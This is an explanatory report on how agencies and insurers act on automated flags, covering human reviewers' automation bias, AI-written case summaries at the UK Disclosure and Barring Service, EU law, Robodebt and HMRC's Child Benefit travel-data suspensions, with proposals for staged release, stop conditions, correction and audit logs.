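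Patients sued Cigna over PxDx, and in 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case go ahead. Cigna had argued that its plans permitted PxDx when they promised a decision by a medical director. The judge rejected a reading under which software could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. He dismissed the claims for wrongful denial of benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, Courthouse News reports. A judge assumes the allegations are true at that stage, so the ruling doesn't establish what the doctors did. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". According to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026 and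 the parties were still gathering evidence.

### When reviewers catch mistakes

The best evidence in favour of human review comes from a fault in software used by the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20, using records of the family's past contact with welfare, courts and health services. If a report scored 18 or higher for the risk that a child would be removed from home, the screen labelled it "mandatory", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

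The county later found that some database searches had wrongly returned zeros, so staff had seen incorrect scores. Most of these were close to the correct scores, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had decided in 11,802 reports.

Staff sometimes overrode the tool, and did so more often when it was wrong. They investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those given that label by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. These were also good choices, since more than half of the underrated families they investigated were then accepted for services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

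For batch vetting the result is less comforting than it first looks. A wrongful flag is a score that is too high, and staff were much worse at spotting those. They investigated wrongly inflated reports about as often as others with the same displayed score, except in the highest range, and even there they went along with most of the mistaken labels. (Some of those families may have deserved an investigation anyway, since "mistaken" here means only that the tool, working properly, would have given a score below 18.)

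Conditions in Allegheny County were also unusually good for human review. Staff had heard the call, and they could open the county's own records, which still had the correct figures that the tool had turned into zeros. They had also done the same job for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well, but they can't tell from their data.

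More recent experiments with current AI tools point to the same weakness. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan were given six written cases along with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for the others, although all of them had taken a course on using AI. Because every doctor got advice, the trial shows that doctors did worse with bad advice than with good advice, but not whether they would have done better with none.

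In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check suggestions from an AI system. Participants who had to correct the errors they found accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because agreeing was easier. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than enthusiasts. An agency can act on the first result by making a rejection take no more clicks than a confirmation. Allegheny County's rule about supervisors instead made rejection take more effort.

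### Reading a summary first

Language models have added a step to review by summarising the file for the reviewer. The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults. Its lists held almost 110,000 people in March 2026, including 6,431 added over the previous year, according to its annual report (DBS, 2026). In most referrals, an employer has reported one person, so this isn't batch vetting, but the same kind of summary could be added to any flagged record.

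In October 2026 the service published an entry on the tool in the government's register of algorithms. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes much of the entry. When a caseworker first opens a referral that came through the online portal, the system attaches a summary of the evidence, citing the source document for each point. One model writes the text, another describes images, and a third helps search the documents. Caseworkers still make every decision at this stage, called triage.

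The caseworkers seem to have enough time for each case. About 16 of them handle about 1,200 cases a month, or three to four a day each. If they do nothing else, that leaves roughly two hours per case, far more than 1.2 seconds.

The danger is that the summary may leave out something important. A caseworker will naturally open the documents to check the points in the summary, but if it doesn't mention a disclosure on page 43, she has no reason to turn to that page. Citations wouldn't prevent this omission. Illingworth points out that the automated checks wouldn't either, because they test whether the summary follows from the passages the system retrieved, not whether it retrieved the right ones.

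An omitted page might clear the person or support barring them, but the procedure protects better against wrongful barring than against wrongly closing a case. If the Disclosure and Barring Service proposes to bar someone, it sends them the evidence and gives them eight weeks to respond. But as the service explains in its guide to the process, a case can end at the first assessment, and then nobody has a reason to read the file again.

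The register entry lists over-reliance as a risk, to be reduced through training, guidance, mandatory reading of the source material, management oversight and quality checks. Illingworth objects that this amounts to telling people to rely on the tool less. That is a little unfair, because having someone else check the work is more than an instruction. Whether the checks work depends on whether the checker reads the file before the summary, which the entry, as Illingworth quotes it, doesn't specify.

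The service tested the tool on invented data, then on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages each, and finally on about 140 real cases. It has not published an accuracy figure. Even if none of the 140 summaries had left out anything important, the true rate of serious omissions could be as high as 2%, by the same arithmetic as the elusion test. At 1,200 cases a month, that rate would mean about 25 summaries a month with serious omissions.

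The service could run an inexpensive trial to find out how the summary affects caseworkers' judgement. For three months, it could show the summary immediately in a randomly chosen half of cases, and in the other half only after the caseworker has read the file and recorded a first view. With 3,600 cases, the trial would probably detect a difference of five percentage points between the shares of cases closed in the two groups. Publishing the register entry at least lets outsiders suggest such a test. The Home Office also uses AI to summarise asylum interviews, but the campaign group Open Rights Group says the tool isn't in the register and that applicants can't see or correct the summaries.

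### What EU law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. In guidance from 2018, the data protection authorities said that an organisation can't avoid the article by having somebody sign each decision as a token gesture. The reviewer has to have the authority and competence to change the decision and has to consider all the relevant data.

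The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, when it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave her a low score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. If the Court had agreed, neither company would have had to answer for the automated part.

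By the same reasoning, a flag might count as a decision if caseworkers nearly always follow it. But the judgment concerned two separate companies and a loan, and it doesn't specify how closely someone has to follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. It is more likely to apply to an agency whose reviewers reject 1% of flags than to one whose reviewers reject 40%.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. High-risk systems include those that authorities use to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits and those that employers use to filter job applications. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These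 duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Act doesn't cover software that only carries out rules written by people. It therefore probably doesn't cover the fixed rule that flagged Ruth Hallam, and it might not cover a system that only matches codes, which is how Cigna describes PxDx. Article 22 applies to any automated processing of personal data, however simple the software.

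### The case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies, and he thinks they can do harm. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, since they miss the system's mistakes and often override it when it is right. He also argues that promising ineffective review makes a faulty system look acceptable, which lets the agency adopt it and shifts blame for its failures from whoever bought the software to a caseworker.

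The Court of Justice accepted the EU's air passenger check largely because officers would review each match. Human review also lets an agency name the person who made each decision, as HMRC could when its staff approved each Child Benefit suspension.

The best reply is that without the rule there would be no reviewer, and a mediocre reviewer is much better than none. In Michigan, the findings that no investigator had touched were the least likely to hold up. In the main example, reviewers who caught only 60% of the 49,975 wrong flags would still spare about 30,000 people. Allegheny County's staff also show that people can notice a system's mistakes when they have other evidence.

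But the reply assumes that the agency would run the check even without promising human review. If it would not have risked acting on flags that are 91% wrong without that promise, then the promise made the check possible and left the 20,000 people whose wrong flags get past the reviewers worse off. Agencies will differ on this, and a government that has already announced the savings will probably go ahead regardless.

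Green would keep the reviewers, but he wants agencies to show that the planned oversight works before they adopt a system, and to submit that evidence for public approval. This seems right, and agencies can test their reviewers during ordinary work, which makes the requirement easier to meet.

### Testing the reviewers

Most agencies already know their override rate, and many take a low one as proof that the check is accurate. It may only mean that reviewers approve whatever they see. Two offices with the same override rate can be in very different positions:

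| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flags that are wrong | 10% | 50% |
| Share of wrong flags that reviewers reject | 60% | 12% |
| Share of right flags that reviewers reject | 1% | 1.8% |
| Override rate | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| Wrong flags upheld, per 1,000 flags | 40 | 440 |

A high rejection rate can mean that the check is poor and reviewers are careful, or that the check is good but reviewers no longer trust it. The forecast made before the run helps interpret the rate in extreme cases. If the forecast was that nine in ten flags would be wrong, but reviewers reject only one in 50, then either the forecast is badly off or reviewers are not reading the files.

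To tell the two offices apart, a manager can plant test cases. She takes records that careful investigation has already cleared, falsely flags them, and mixes them into the queue. If reviewers reject 60 out of 100 of these false flags, they are catching between 50% and 70% of wrong flags. She should also plant some flags known to be right, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. Reviewers should know that the queue contains test cases but not which ones they are. The manager must remove the test cases before any letters go out. Airports similarly insert images of fictitious weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags.

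Planted cases may be easier than real ones, so some real ones should go to a second reviewer who doesn't know what the first decided. Their agreement rate can be misleading. If both uphold 95% of flags without reading anything, they will agree about 90% of the time by chance. How often both reviewers rejected a flag that at least one of them rejected is more informative. A senior colleague should settle the disagreements from the evidence.

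Comparing reviewers takes almost no effort if the software assigns flags at random. With 500 flags each and an average override rate of 30%, nearly every reviewer should fall between 26% and 34% by chance alone. A reviewer at 5% or 60% is either skimming or applying a different standard. Comparison won't reveal a problem that the whole office shares, such as Michigan's averaging of wages, because everyone's rate would look normal.

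Time spent on each case is the easiest measure to record but also the easiest to fake, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. Very short times are still hard to explain, since nobody reads a 40-page file in 20 seconds. If the system also records which documents a reviewer opened, a manager can count the decisions made without opening any. Managers should use these figures to find cases worth reviewing again. If the figures become targets, as counts of cleared cases seem to have been on Cigna's monthly scorecards, reviewers will learn to meet them.

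## Acting on flags: staged release, notice and correction

Reviewers will uphold some wrong flags however well an agency tests them, and the harm depends on what the agency does next. It can ask first, writing to the person and continuing to pay while it waits for an answer. It can suspend first, stopping the payment and then asking for evidence. Or it can decide first, ending the claim or demanding money back and leaving the person to appeal.

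Whether HMRC questions a family before or after suspending its Child Benefit determines who goes without money while a flag is checked. At the 2026-27 rates given by the National Audit Office, the benefit is worth about £195 a month to a family with two children. If HMRC asks first, the public loses that amount for each month it takes to confirm a correct flag, though HMRC may recover some of it later. If HMRC suspends first and the flag is wrong, an entitled family goes without £195 a month until it proves its case. So if both kinds of case take equally long, suspending first withholds more from entitled families than it saves the public whenever fewer than half of the flags are right. Entitled families eventually get their money back and the public may not, but waiting for £195 is much harder for a household with rent due than for HMRC.

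Suspending first makes sense when most flags are right and the money would be hard to recover, as with a large single payment about to go to an overseas account. Deciding first is the hardest to defend, because the person has to overturn a decision instead of answering a question, and may already be repaying a debt they don't owe.

### What silence after a letter shows

An agency that contacts people before acting on a flag still needs a rule for those who don't reply. The usual rule is to treat silence as a sign that the flag was right. Silence is some evidence of this, because a family that has emigrated won't open a letter sent to its old address, and people who know they aren't entitled have little reason to write back.

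But people who are entitled to benefits also fail to reply. They may have moved across town, read English badly, or put off a form that asks for three months of bank statements. One advice group warned HMRC that its letters can take weeks to arrive, which uses up much of a one-month deadline, according to *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, an article from the Northern Irish news site The Detail.

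When a flagged person doesn't reply, the chance that the flag is right depends on how accurate the flags were to begin with. In the example of 10 million records, the check flags 4,750 people correctly and 49,975 wrongly. If 80% of the correctly flagged people don't reply, compared with only 20% of the others, the people who don't reply will include 3,800 with the condition and 9,995 without it. The chance that a flag is right rises from 8.7% to about 28% when there is no reply, so an agency that ends every unanswered claim will be wrong nearly three times out of four. If 60% of the flags had been right to begin with, the same reply rates would have raised that chance to 86%.

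A second attempt by phone or text makes silence more informative, because it reaches people who never saw the letter. If half of the silent people who are entitled respond and none of the others do, the share of those still silent who are not entitled rises from 28% to 43%. That is still too low to justify ending a claim, so the agency would have to look for evidence itself.

HMRC also stops Child Benefit for older teenagers whose parents don't reply to its reminder, which went to about 1.5 million parents in 2026, according to its *Extend Child Benefit for your teen before 31 August*. This is easier to defend than ending a claim after an unanswered letter from a batch run. The reminder comes at a predictable point, when many teenagers leave education, and parents can reply in minutes on an app.

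### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, treated missing evidence as proof of a debt. The Department of Human Services compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported each fortnight with the annual earnings in their tax office records. If the totals differed, the department asked the person to explain, sometimes about work from five years earlier. If the person didn't reply or no longer had the payslips, the software spread the annual figure evenly over the year, or over the employment dates on file, and calculated a debt.

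Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Mia works for the first half of the tax year at A$2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the remaining 13 fortnights and correctly receives the full benefit, A$6,500 in all.

Mia earned A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 across all 26 fortnights. Someone earning that much would be entitled to only A$50 a fortnight. The software therefore calculates that Mia should have received A$650 while she was out of work, and bills her for the other A$5,850 she was paid, although she owes nothing.

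Michigan made the same mistake with quarterly wages. The comparison with tax records was a reasonable way to choose whom to ask, since some people did under-report their earnings. But the benefit depended on when people had earned the money, which the comparison couldn't show.

Before Australia's automated debt scheme, staff investigated each mismatch and could require an employer to hand over pay records. The department cut most of this work and left people to find the records themselves. It had handled about 20,000 such cases a year, but in late 2016 it was sending about 20,000 letters a week. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2017 that the early letters didn't include the department's compliance helpline number. Some people first learned of their debt from a collection agency.

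Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and in November 2019 the government conceded that averaged income alone could not establish it. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported in July 2023. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found that before the scheme began, government lawyers had advised that averaging income this way didn't fit social security law, and that the proposal put to Cabinet didn't mention this problem. She also concluded that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled, which he denies.

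The government had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. It dropped the debts, refunded the A$751 million it had collected, and paid A$112 million in a class action settlement that the Federal Court approved in 2021. Evidence from the Royal Commission led to a new claim, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval. According to the Royal Commission, the scheme cost more to run than it saved.

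### The American rule on verification and notice

The US Congress had legislated against this kind of error in 1988, when it added rules on computer matching to the Privacy Act. An agency may not suspend, reduce or end a federal benefit, or take other adverse action, because of a match until it has independently verified the information. Before acting, it must also send the person its findings, explain how to contest them, and then wait for the programme's normal response period, or for 30 days if the programme has none.

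When income or an asset is involved, the law requires the agency to confirm the amount, whether the person had the use of it, and the period in which they had it. Checking the period would have saved Mia from her debt. Checking who had the use of an asset protects, for example, a woman whose name is on her elderly father's bank account so that she can pay his bills.

An agency's data integrity board, a panel of officials that oversees its matching, can waive verification if the data only identify the person and state what benefits the source agency paid them, and if the board is highly confident that the data are accurate. The waiver is sensible because an agency usually knows what it has paid out, and the person still gets notice. An agency may also act before the notice period ends if waiting would threaten public health or safety.

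The limits on who and what the law covers matter more. It protects only citizens and permanent residents, so most of the 55 million people with US visas can't rely on it. Its definition of matching also excludes several kinds of checks, including security clearance checks and some tax matches.

Notice alone is a weaker protection. Texas gave flagged voters 30 days to prove their citizenship, but in many cases nobody had verified the flag first. In 2025, HMRC gave families a month to reply to its enquiries, but it stopped their payments on the day it opened each one.

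### The Child Benefit pilot

HMRC began talking to the Home Office in 2021 about using travel records to find claimants who had moved abroad. The law that lets them share data requires a pilot, which HMRC ran from March to December 2024. It sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants, and the Home Office identified 4,262 who appeared to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks.

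HMRC removed 79 of these, such as claimants who had died or no longer received the benefit. Experienced staff then cleared another 527 by finding evidence of a continuing UK job in the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, through which employers report wages and deduct tax. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656, immediately suspended their payments, and found that 61% were ineligible.

The pilot's result was good by the usual standards. HMRC's other Child Benefit enquiries found fraud or error about half the time, and HMRC estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in wrong payments. The sample was random, so it can also be used to estimate prevalence. The 2,245 ineligible claimants were 1.1% of the sample, which would be about 77,000 families nationally, close to the 75,000 HMRC expected to find over five years.

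The pilot also stopped payments to 1,411 families who were entitled to them, 39% of the families whose payments it suspended. But HMRC told the National Audit Office that the high proportion of ineligible claims had confirmed its reasons for suspending payments immediately.

HMRC's early assessment of the pilot was even more favourable. In November 2025 it told MPs that nearly three-quarters of the enquiries had found non-compliance, according to *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025), Beyond the Vote's summary of its letter. Appeals could explain most of the difference, since The Detail reports that about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were later overturned.

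### Three changes before the rollout

HMRC planned to use experienced tax credits staff for the national rollout, but they weren't available in time, so it used temporary staff. It takes some skill to judge from pay records whether someone really has a UK job. At a workshop in May 2025, HMRC staff decided to move the employment check from the start of the process to the end, so that it came after the suspension.

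The pilot had already shown roughly what removing the check would do. Without it, HMRC would have suspended 4,183 claimants instead of 3,656, and the share who were ineligible would have fallen from 61% to 54%. HMRC did not formally assess the risks of the change, and no single senior official was responsible for the project.

The same workshop changed the letter. The version for travel to most European countries now had 14 pages and 73 questions, up from 14 questions in the pilot. HMRC had learned that it needed more information from people whose right to the benefit came from the Brexit withdrawal agreement, but it sent the long form to every claimant who had travelled to one of those countries, whatever their nationality. It never tested the form or asked any of its own customer service specialists to help design it.

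The third change, from one year of travel data to five, was unplanned, and HMRC missed it at first because the proportion of claimants matched stayed about the same. As a result, some families lost payments for a child who had not yet been born at the time of the supposed absence.

These changes made HMRC more dependent on travel data with known gaps. The records came mostly from details that passengers supply before they travel, so they included people who never boarded, such as a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. HMRC also used only flight data, so someone who flew out and came back by ferry appeared not to have returned. The same happened to people from Northern Ireland who flew home through Dublin and crossed the land border, where there are no passport checks.

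The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes a Belfast mother who flew to Italy for a short break and returned through Dublin. HMRC wrote to her that its information showed she had left the UK on 19 May 2025 and that it had no record of her return. The letter was specific enough for her to dispute. Advisers later suggested that HMRC should also ask people whether they had travelled at all.

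Simon Pilbrow's case combined several of the faults. He spent five days in Vienna with his family in 2023, flying both ways through Heathrow, and HMRC stopped his payments two years later. He works at Tesco, so checking his pay records would probably have cleared him. If HMRC had used the pilot's one-year window, it would not have seen the trip.

### How many families lost payments wrongly

Between August and October 2025, HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. By April 2026 it had reached these results:

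| Outcome | Claimants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed eligible after an enquiry | 8,829 | 37% |
| Cleared by the employment check | 5,327 | 22% |
| Confirmed ineligible | 9,010 | 38% |
| Not yet settled | 628 | 3% |

When it published its findings, the National Audit Office announced that "over 8000" eligible claimants had lost payments without warning. That figure appears to count only the first row. The 5,327 people in the second row also lost their payments, until HMRC restored the employment check and reinstated them. The two rows add up to 14,156, or 59% of the total. The Detail had reported 13,700 in March, from a slightly earlier count on the same basis. Marks (2026), a letter to MPs from HMRC's chief executive, gives the newest figure, about 14,400 in late July, with 9,300 ineligible and 100 undecided.

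The larger figures are the right ones for judging the harm because they include everyone who lost payments and was later cleared, though they aren't an exact count of entitled families. The restored employment check was simpler than the pilot's and favoured the claimant. HMRC also let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so it may have cleared some who had left. But some of the 9,300 may be entitled people who never replied.

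Earlier figures were less accurate. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* gave a higher total, which HMRC later revised. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) attributes the errors to cases that HMRC had assessed but never opened.

The success rate was also misleadingly low for months. In December, only 8% of closed cases were ineligible, but by February 41% were. The rate rose because entitled families had rushed to prove their case, while HMRC settled most of the ineligible cases in January and February.

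### The repairs and the second rollout

HMRC realised in mid-October that something was wrong. By the end of the month it had stopped opening enquiries and was running the employment check on everyone whose payments it had suspended. It set up a dedicated phone team, apologised, and gave people four more weeks to reply. It had confirmed 76% of eligible claims by mid-November and 93% by the end of December. The repair was fairly quick, but about 1,000 entitled families were still waiting in January.

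The first rollout saved an estimated £60 million before costs, against the £128 million HMRC had expected from its first year. Suspending payments before asking for evidence contributed little to that saving. If HMRC had kept paying all 9,300 ineligible claimants for another month while it asked, it would have paid out about £1.8 million more, or 3% of the savings, assuming two children per family. The 14,400 eligible families would have kept about £2.8 million a month.

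In the second rollout, which began in March 2026, HMRC now gives claimants at least a month to reply before it suspends payments, and a further month before it makes a decision. It checks employment records at the start, includes ferry and rail journeys, and leaves out people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland. The new form has 15 to 18 questions, and claimants no longer need letters from a school or doctor. The employment check still can't clear people who are self-employed or live on benefits.

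HMRC capped new enquiries at 50 a week, then at 100 from late April, and a separate team checked every case. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650. Nearly half of the closed cases were ineligible. The final ineligible share could well be higher if entitled families are again the first to reply. Marks expects total savings to fall short of the £350 million forecast in 2024, and HMRC is considering using travel data from a longer period to make up some of the shortfall. It promises to exclude absences from before the claim began this time.

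### How fast to release flags

The busiest week of the first rollout began on 20 October, after HMRC had noticed the problem. HMRC opened 5,240 enquiries that week. About 5,600 families lost their payments between that Monday and the stop. If they were typical, more than 3,000 of them were entitled to the money.

Complaints always arrive late, because a family has to receive the letter or miss a payment before it can object. When HMRC was opening more enquiries every week, the complaints it received were about earlier and smaller batches. A simple rule gives the damage to expect:

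people wrongly hit = weekly volume × share of flags that are wrong × (weeks until the fault is noticed + weeks until release stops)

HMRC increased its volume of enquiries in mid-September and opened an average of about 3,600 a week until late October. About 60% of the flags were wrong, and HMRC took roughly four weeks to notice the fault and two more to stop. The rule gives 3,600 × 0.6 × 6, or about 13,000 families wrongly flagged, which is most of the actual total. At 50 enquiries a week, the same fault and delays would have affected 180 families.

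The same rule can set a weekly limit from the number of wrongful suspensions the head of an agency would accept before a stop. If that number is 300, the limit is 300 / (0.6 × 6), or about 83 a week. An agency that asks the family about a flag before acting on it can go faster, because a wrong flag then takes some of the family's time and worries them, but they lose no income.

At 50 cases a week, a national check of 23,794 cases would take nine years, so the volume has to grow, but only after results come in. Suppose an agency starts with 200 cases and doubles the number every six weeks as long as nothing goes wrong. It will have released 25,400 cases after seven stages, in about ten months. If 60% of the flags turn out to be wrong, the agency will learn this from the first stage, when it has acted on wrong flags against 120 families. The slower pace means that some ineligible people receive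 money for longer, but that cost is modest for a benefit of this size.

HMRC began slowly, with 200 to 400 enquiries a week in August, but it didn't wait for the outcomes before expanding. Judging by its weekly figures, it had closed only about 240 of the first 2,000 enquiries when it sharply increased the volume in mid-September. The outcomes of the 219 enquiries from the opening week could have been enough to show that the rollout differed from the pilot. If 39% were ineligible, as in the rollout overall, the margin of error would have been about 6.5 percentage points, much smaller than the 22-point gap from the pilot's 61%.

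An agency can judge the accuracy of a batch of flags before the slow cases close. Once half the people flagged in a batch have proved eligible, at most half of the flags can be right, however the remaining cases turn out. This measure divides by all the cases opened, not only those closed, so it avoids the error in HMRC's early success rates.

### When to stop

HMRC had plenty of information during the rollout. The Treasury minister Tomlinson (2026) said in written answers to Parliament, *Child Benefit*, that arrangements were in place for sharing weekly figures and feedback from compliance teams. Calls from affected claimants rose from 132 in the week of 15 September to 1,131 in the week of 29 September, about two weeks before HMRC recognised the problem. HMRC had expected more calls as it opened more enquiries, but it had no targets for claimants' experience against which to judge when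 there were too many.

An agency should therefore write down its stop conditions before the run. These would have suited the Child Benefit check:

- Stop all new suspensions if more than 40% of any batch has already proved eligible, since the pilot's figure was 39%.
- Stop for a region, data source or rule if most of its first 30 settled cases are wrong. In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 people flagged turned out to be eligible.
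- Stop if calls per 100 letters, counted a fixed number of weeks after posting, are more than half as high again as in the pilot.
- Release nothing new while evidence from claimants has been waiting more than two weeks for someone to read it.
- Return to the smallest batch size whenever the data, the letter or the order of the checks changes.

The third condition follows each batch separately because an influx of new cases can lower the overall call rate and make it look like an improvement. Calls to HMRC fell from 10% of open enquiries in mid-August to 4% in mid-September, when thousands of new cases began to enter the total before the families concerned had time to ring.

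The numbers in the list are judgements, and an agency might choose others. It matters more that the run stops without a meeting, and that only a named senior official can restart it, after staff have found the cause. False alarms will sometimes interrupt a sound check for a week or two, but an agency can usually recover from a short delay more easily than from several thousand wrongful suspensions.

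### Correcting a fault for everyone

When someone successfully challenges a flag, most agencies correct that person's record and close the case, which leaves the fault in place for everyone else it affects. If Ruth Hallam gets her heating allowance back by sending in her payslips, the other 899 school staff with the same arrears are still without theirs.

The agency should first correct the fault, which in Ruth's case means changing the rule to use average pay over the year. It should then run the corrected check on the same extract. Anyone whom the old version flagged and the new one doesn't was probably flagged because of the fault, and the agency can reinstate them without waiting to hear from them. It should repeat this for earlier runs, because the rule may have been wrongly flagging people for years. The comparison will also find people whom the old rule wrongly missed, such as someone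 with high earnings who took unpaid leave in May. They should receive notice and go through the ordinary process, like anyone else with a new flag.

HMRC did something close to this when it ran the employment check on its open cases and reinstated 5,327 payments. Most of those families didn't have to finish providing evidence, though the split is approximate because HMRC told MPs it couldn't fully separate them from the people who had sent evidence in, according to Tomlinson. Old faults are harder to correct. HMRC is still trying to identify families who may have missed out on Child Benefit or tax credits because of a 2014 change to the law, according to *Backdated Child Benefit payments* by LITRG, a UK group that campaigns on tax for people on low incomes.

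People usually still have to ask for compensation. By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 to 51 claimants, fewer than one in 250 of those whose payments it had wrongly suspended. HMRC cited the low total as a sign that claimants' experience had not been too bad, but people had to show financial loss or distress to get anything, and many were probably just glad to have their payments back. A flat £50 for each of the 14,400 families, paid without an application, would have cost £720,000, a little over 1% of the savings.

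By the time an agency finds a fault, it may have passed names to the police, a debt collector or another department, and correcting its own database does not correct their copies. In Missouri, for example, the counties already had the lists of suspected noncitizens when clerks found eligible voters on them. An agency that shares flags should record who received each one. When it withdraws a flag, it should tell every recipient which records to change, and ask each of them to say what they did with the information and confirm that they have reversed it. A debt collector who only deletes the name may leave a default on the person's credit file.

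## Logs, audits and legal accountability

An audit log records which data, rule or model version and reviewer produced each outcome. An agency that has to tell a debt collector which names to delete, for example, must know which names it sent, when and why. Two years after a run, the staff who carried it out may have left, the live database will hold newer values and the supplier may have replaced the software, so the log may be the only way to find out why someone lost a payment.

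### One person's entry

The entry below is for Ruth Hallam, whose arrears pushed her over the monthly limit for the heating allowance. In this version, the reviewer looked only at her May pay and upheld the flag.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run and record | June 2026 run, record 218,404 |
| Input as it stood | May pay £1,700; allowance in payment |
| Source dates | Allowance extract of 1 June; payroll file for 1–31 May, which arrived on 3 June |
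| Link | Same National Insurance number; score of 28.3 on names and birth date |
| Rule version | Earnings rule 3.1: flag if the latest month's pay is above £1,500 |
| Model and prompt | None |
| Output | Flag, 8 June, 14:02 |
| Reviewer | Reviewer 27 opened May's pay only, spent 1 minute 50 seconds, upheld the flag |
| Action | Suspended payment on 10 June; sent letter version 5 on 11 June |
| Shared with | Nobody |
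| Correction | Payslips arrived 24 June; restored payment and paid arrears on 1 July; cause: one-off back pay; rule 3.2 uses average pay over the year |

A stranger could work out from this entry that the rule was bad and that the reviewer never saw the data for April, mostly because the input line records the figures used. Storing a pointer to the payroll database instead would save space, but employers correct their payroll data, so by 2028 the pointer may lead to a figure that nobody used in 2026.

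If a language model had read Ruth's file, the entry would also need the exact prompt, the dated model version, the settings and the full reply, including any replies the software rejected. If the same request included 24 other files, the log should identify them and their order, since they may have affected her result. The agency should also log the people it didn't flag, or nobody can later measure what the check missed. Their entries need only the input, the dates, the link, the version and the result.

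A log is weak evidence if staff can edit it without leaving a trace. Corrections should be added as new lines, with the old ones left in place. The software can also add a hash to each line, a short fingerprint computed from the line's text and the previous line's hash. Changing an old line would then change every hash after it. Somebody who controls the whole system could recompute all the hashes, so the agency should send the latest one to an outside body every day. These measures can't show whether a line was true when it was written.

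### The run as a whole

Some faults don't show up in any single entry. For each run, the agency should keep the number of records at every step.

| Step | Records |
|---|---|
| Extract from the live system | 400,000 |
| Closed or duplicate claims | 3,100 |
| Claims with a payroll entry | 297,600 |
| Claims with no payroll entry | 99,300 |
| Flags | 5,200 |
| Flags that reviewers upheld | 3,900 |
| Suspended payments | 3,912 |

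The last two figures should agree, but twelve people have lost their allowance without an upheld flag, perhaps because someone uploaded an old list. The 99,300 claims with no payroll entry are also worth checking. Many will belong to pensioners, but if the previous run had only 70,000 such claims, part of the payroll file may be missing.

Counts can miss a change in the data, as when HMRC's travel data went from one year to five and the share of claimants matched barely moved. The run record therefore needs to include the earliest and latest date in each file, along with the thresholds and other settings, a copy of the letter and the names of the people who approved the run.

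It should also list known faults, when each was reported, and what the agency decided to do about it. Officials may be reluctant to write this down, because it is the first thing a claimant's lawyer will ask for. But the faults will do the same damage whether or not anyone records them, and whoever takes over the check will need the list.

### Replaying, explaining and judging a decision

An auditor can examine Ruth's flag in three ways. They can replay it by running the stored input through the stored version of the rule and checking that the same flag comes out. They can explain it by naming the facts and the rule that produced it, and what would have prevented it. They can also judge whether it was right by finding out whether Ruth was entitled to the allowance, which takes evidence from outside the system, such as her payslips for the whole year.

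Ruth's flag was wrong, and so were the flags on the other 899 school staff. Yet replaying her case produces the same flag, and one sentence about May's pay and the monthly limit explains it. An audit that replayed all 900 cases would find 100% agreement. Robodebt would also have passed such an audit, since its software would have billed Mia for the same A$5,850 every time.

Agencies sometimes publish a replay result as if it measured correctness, and SAVE's official accuracy rate comes close to this.

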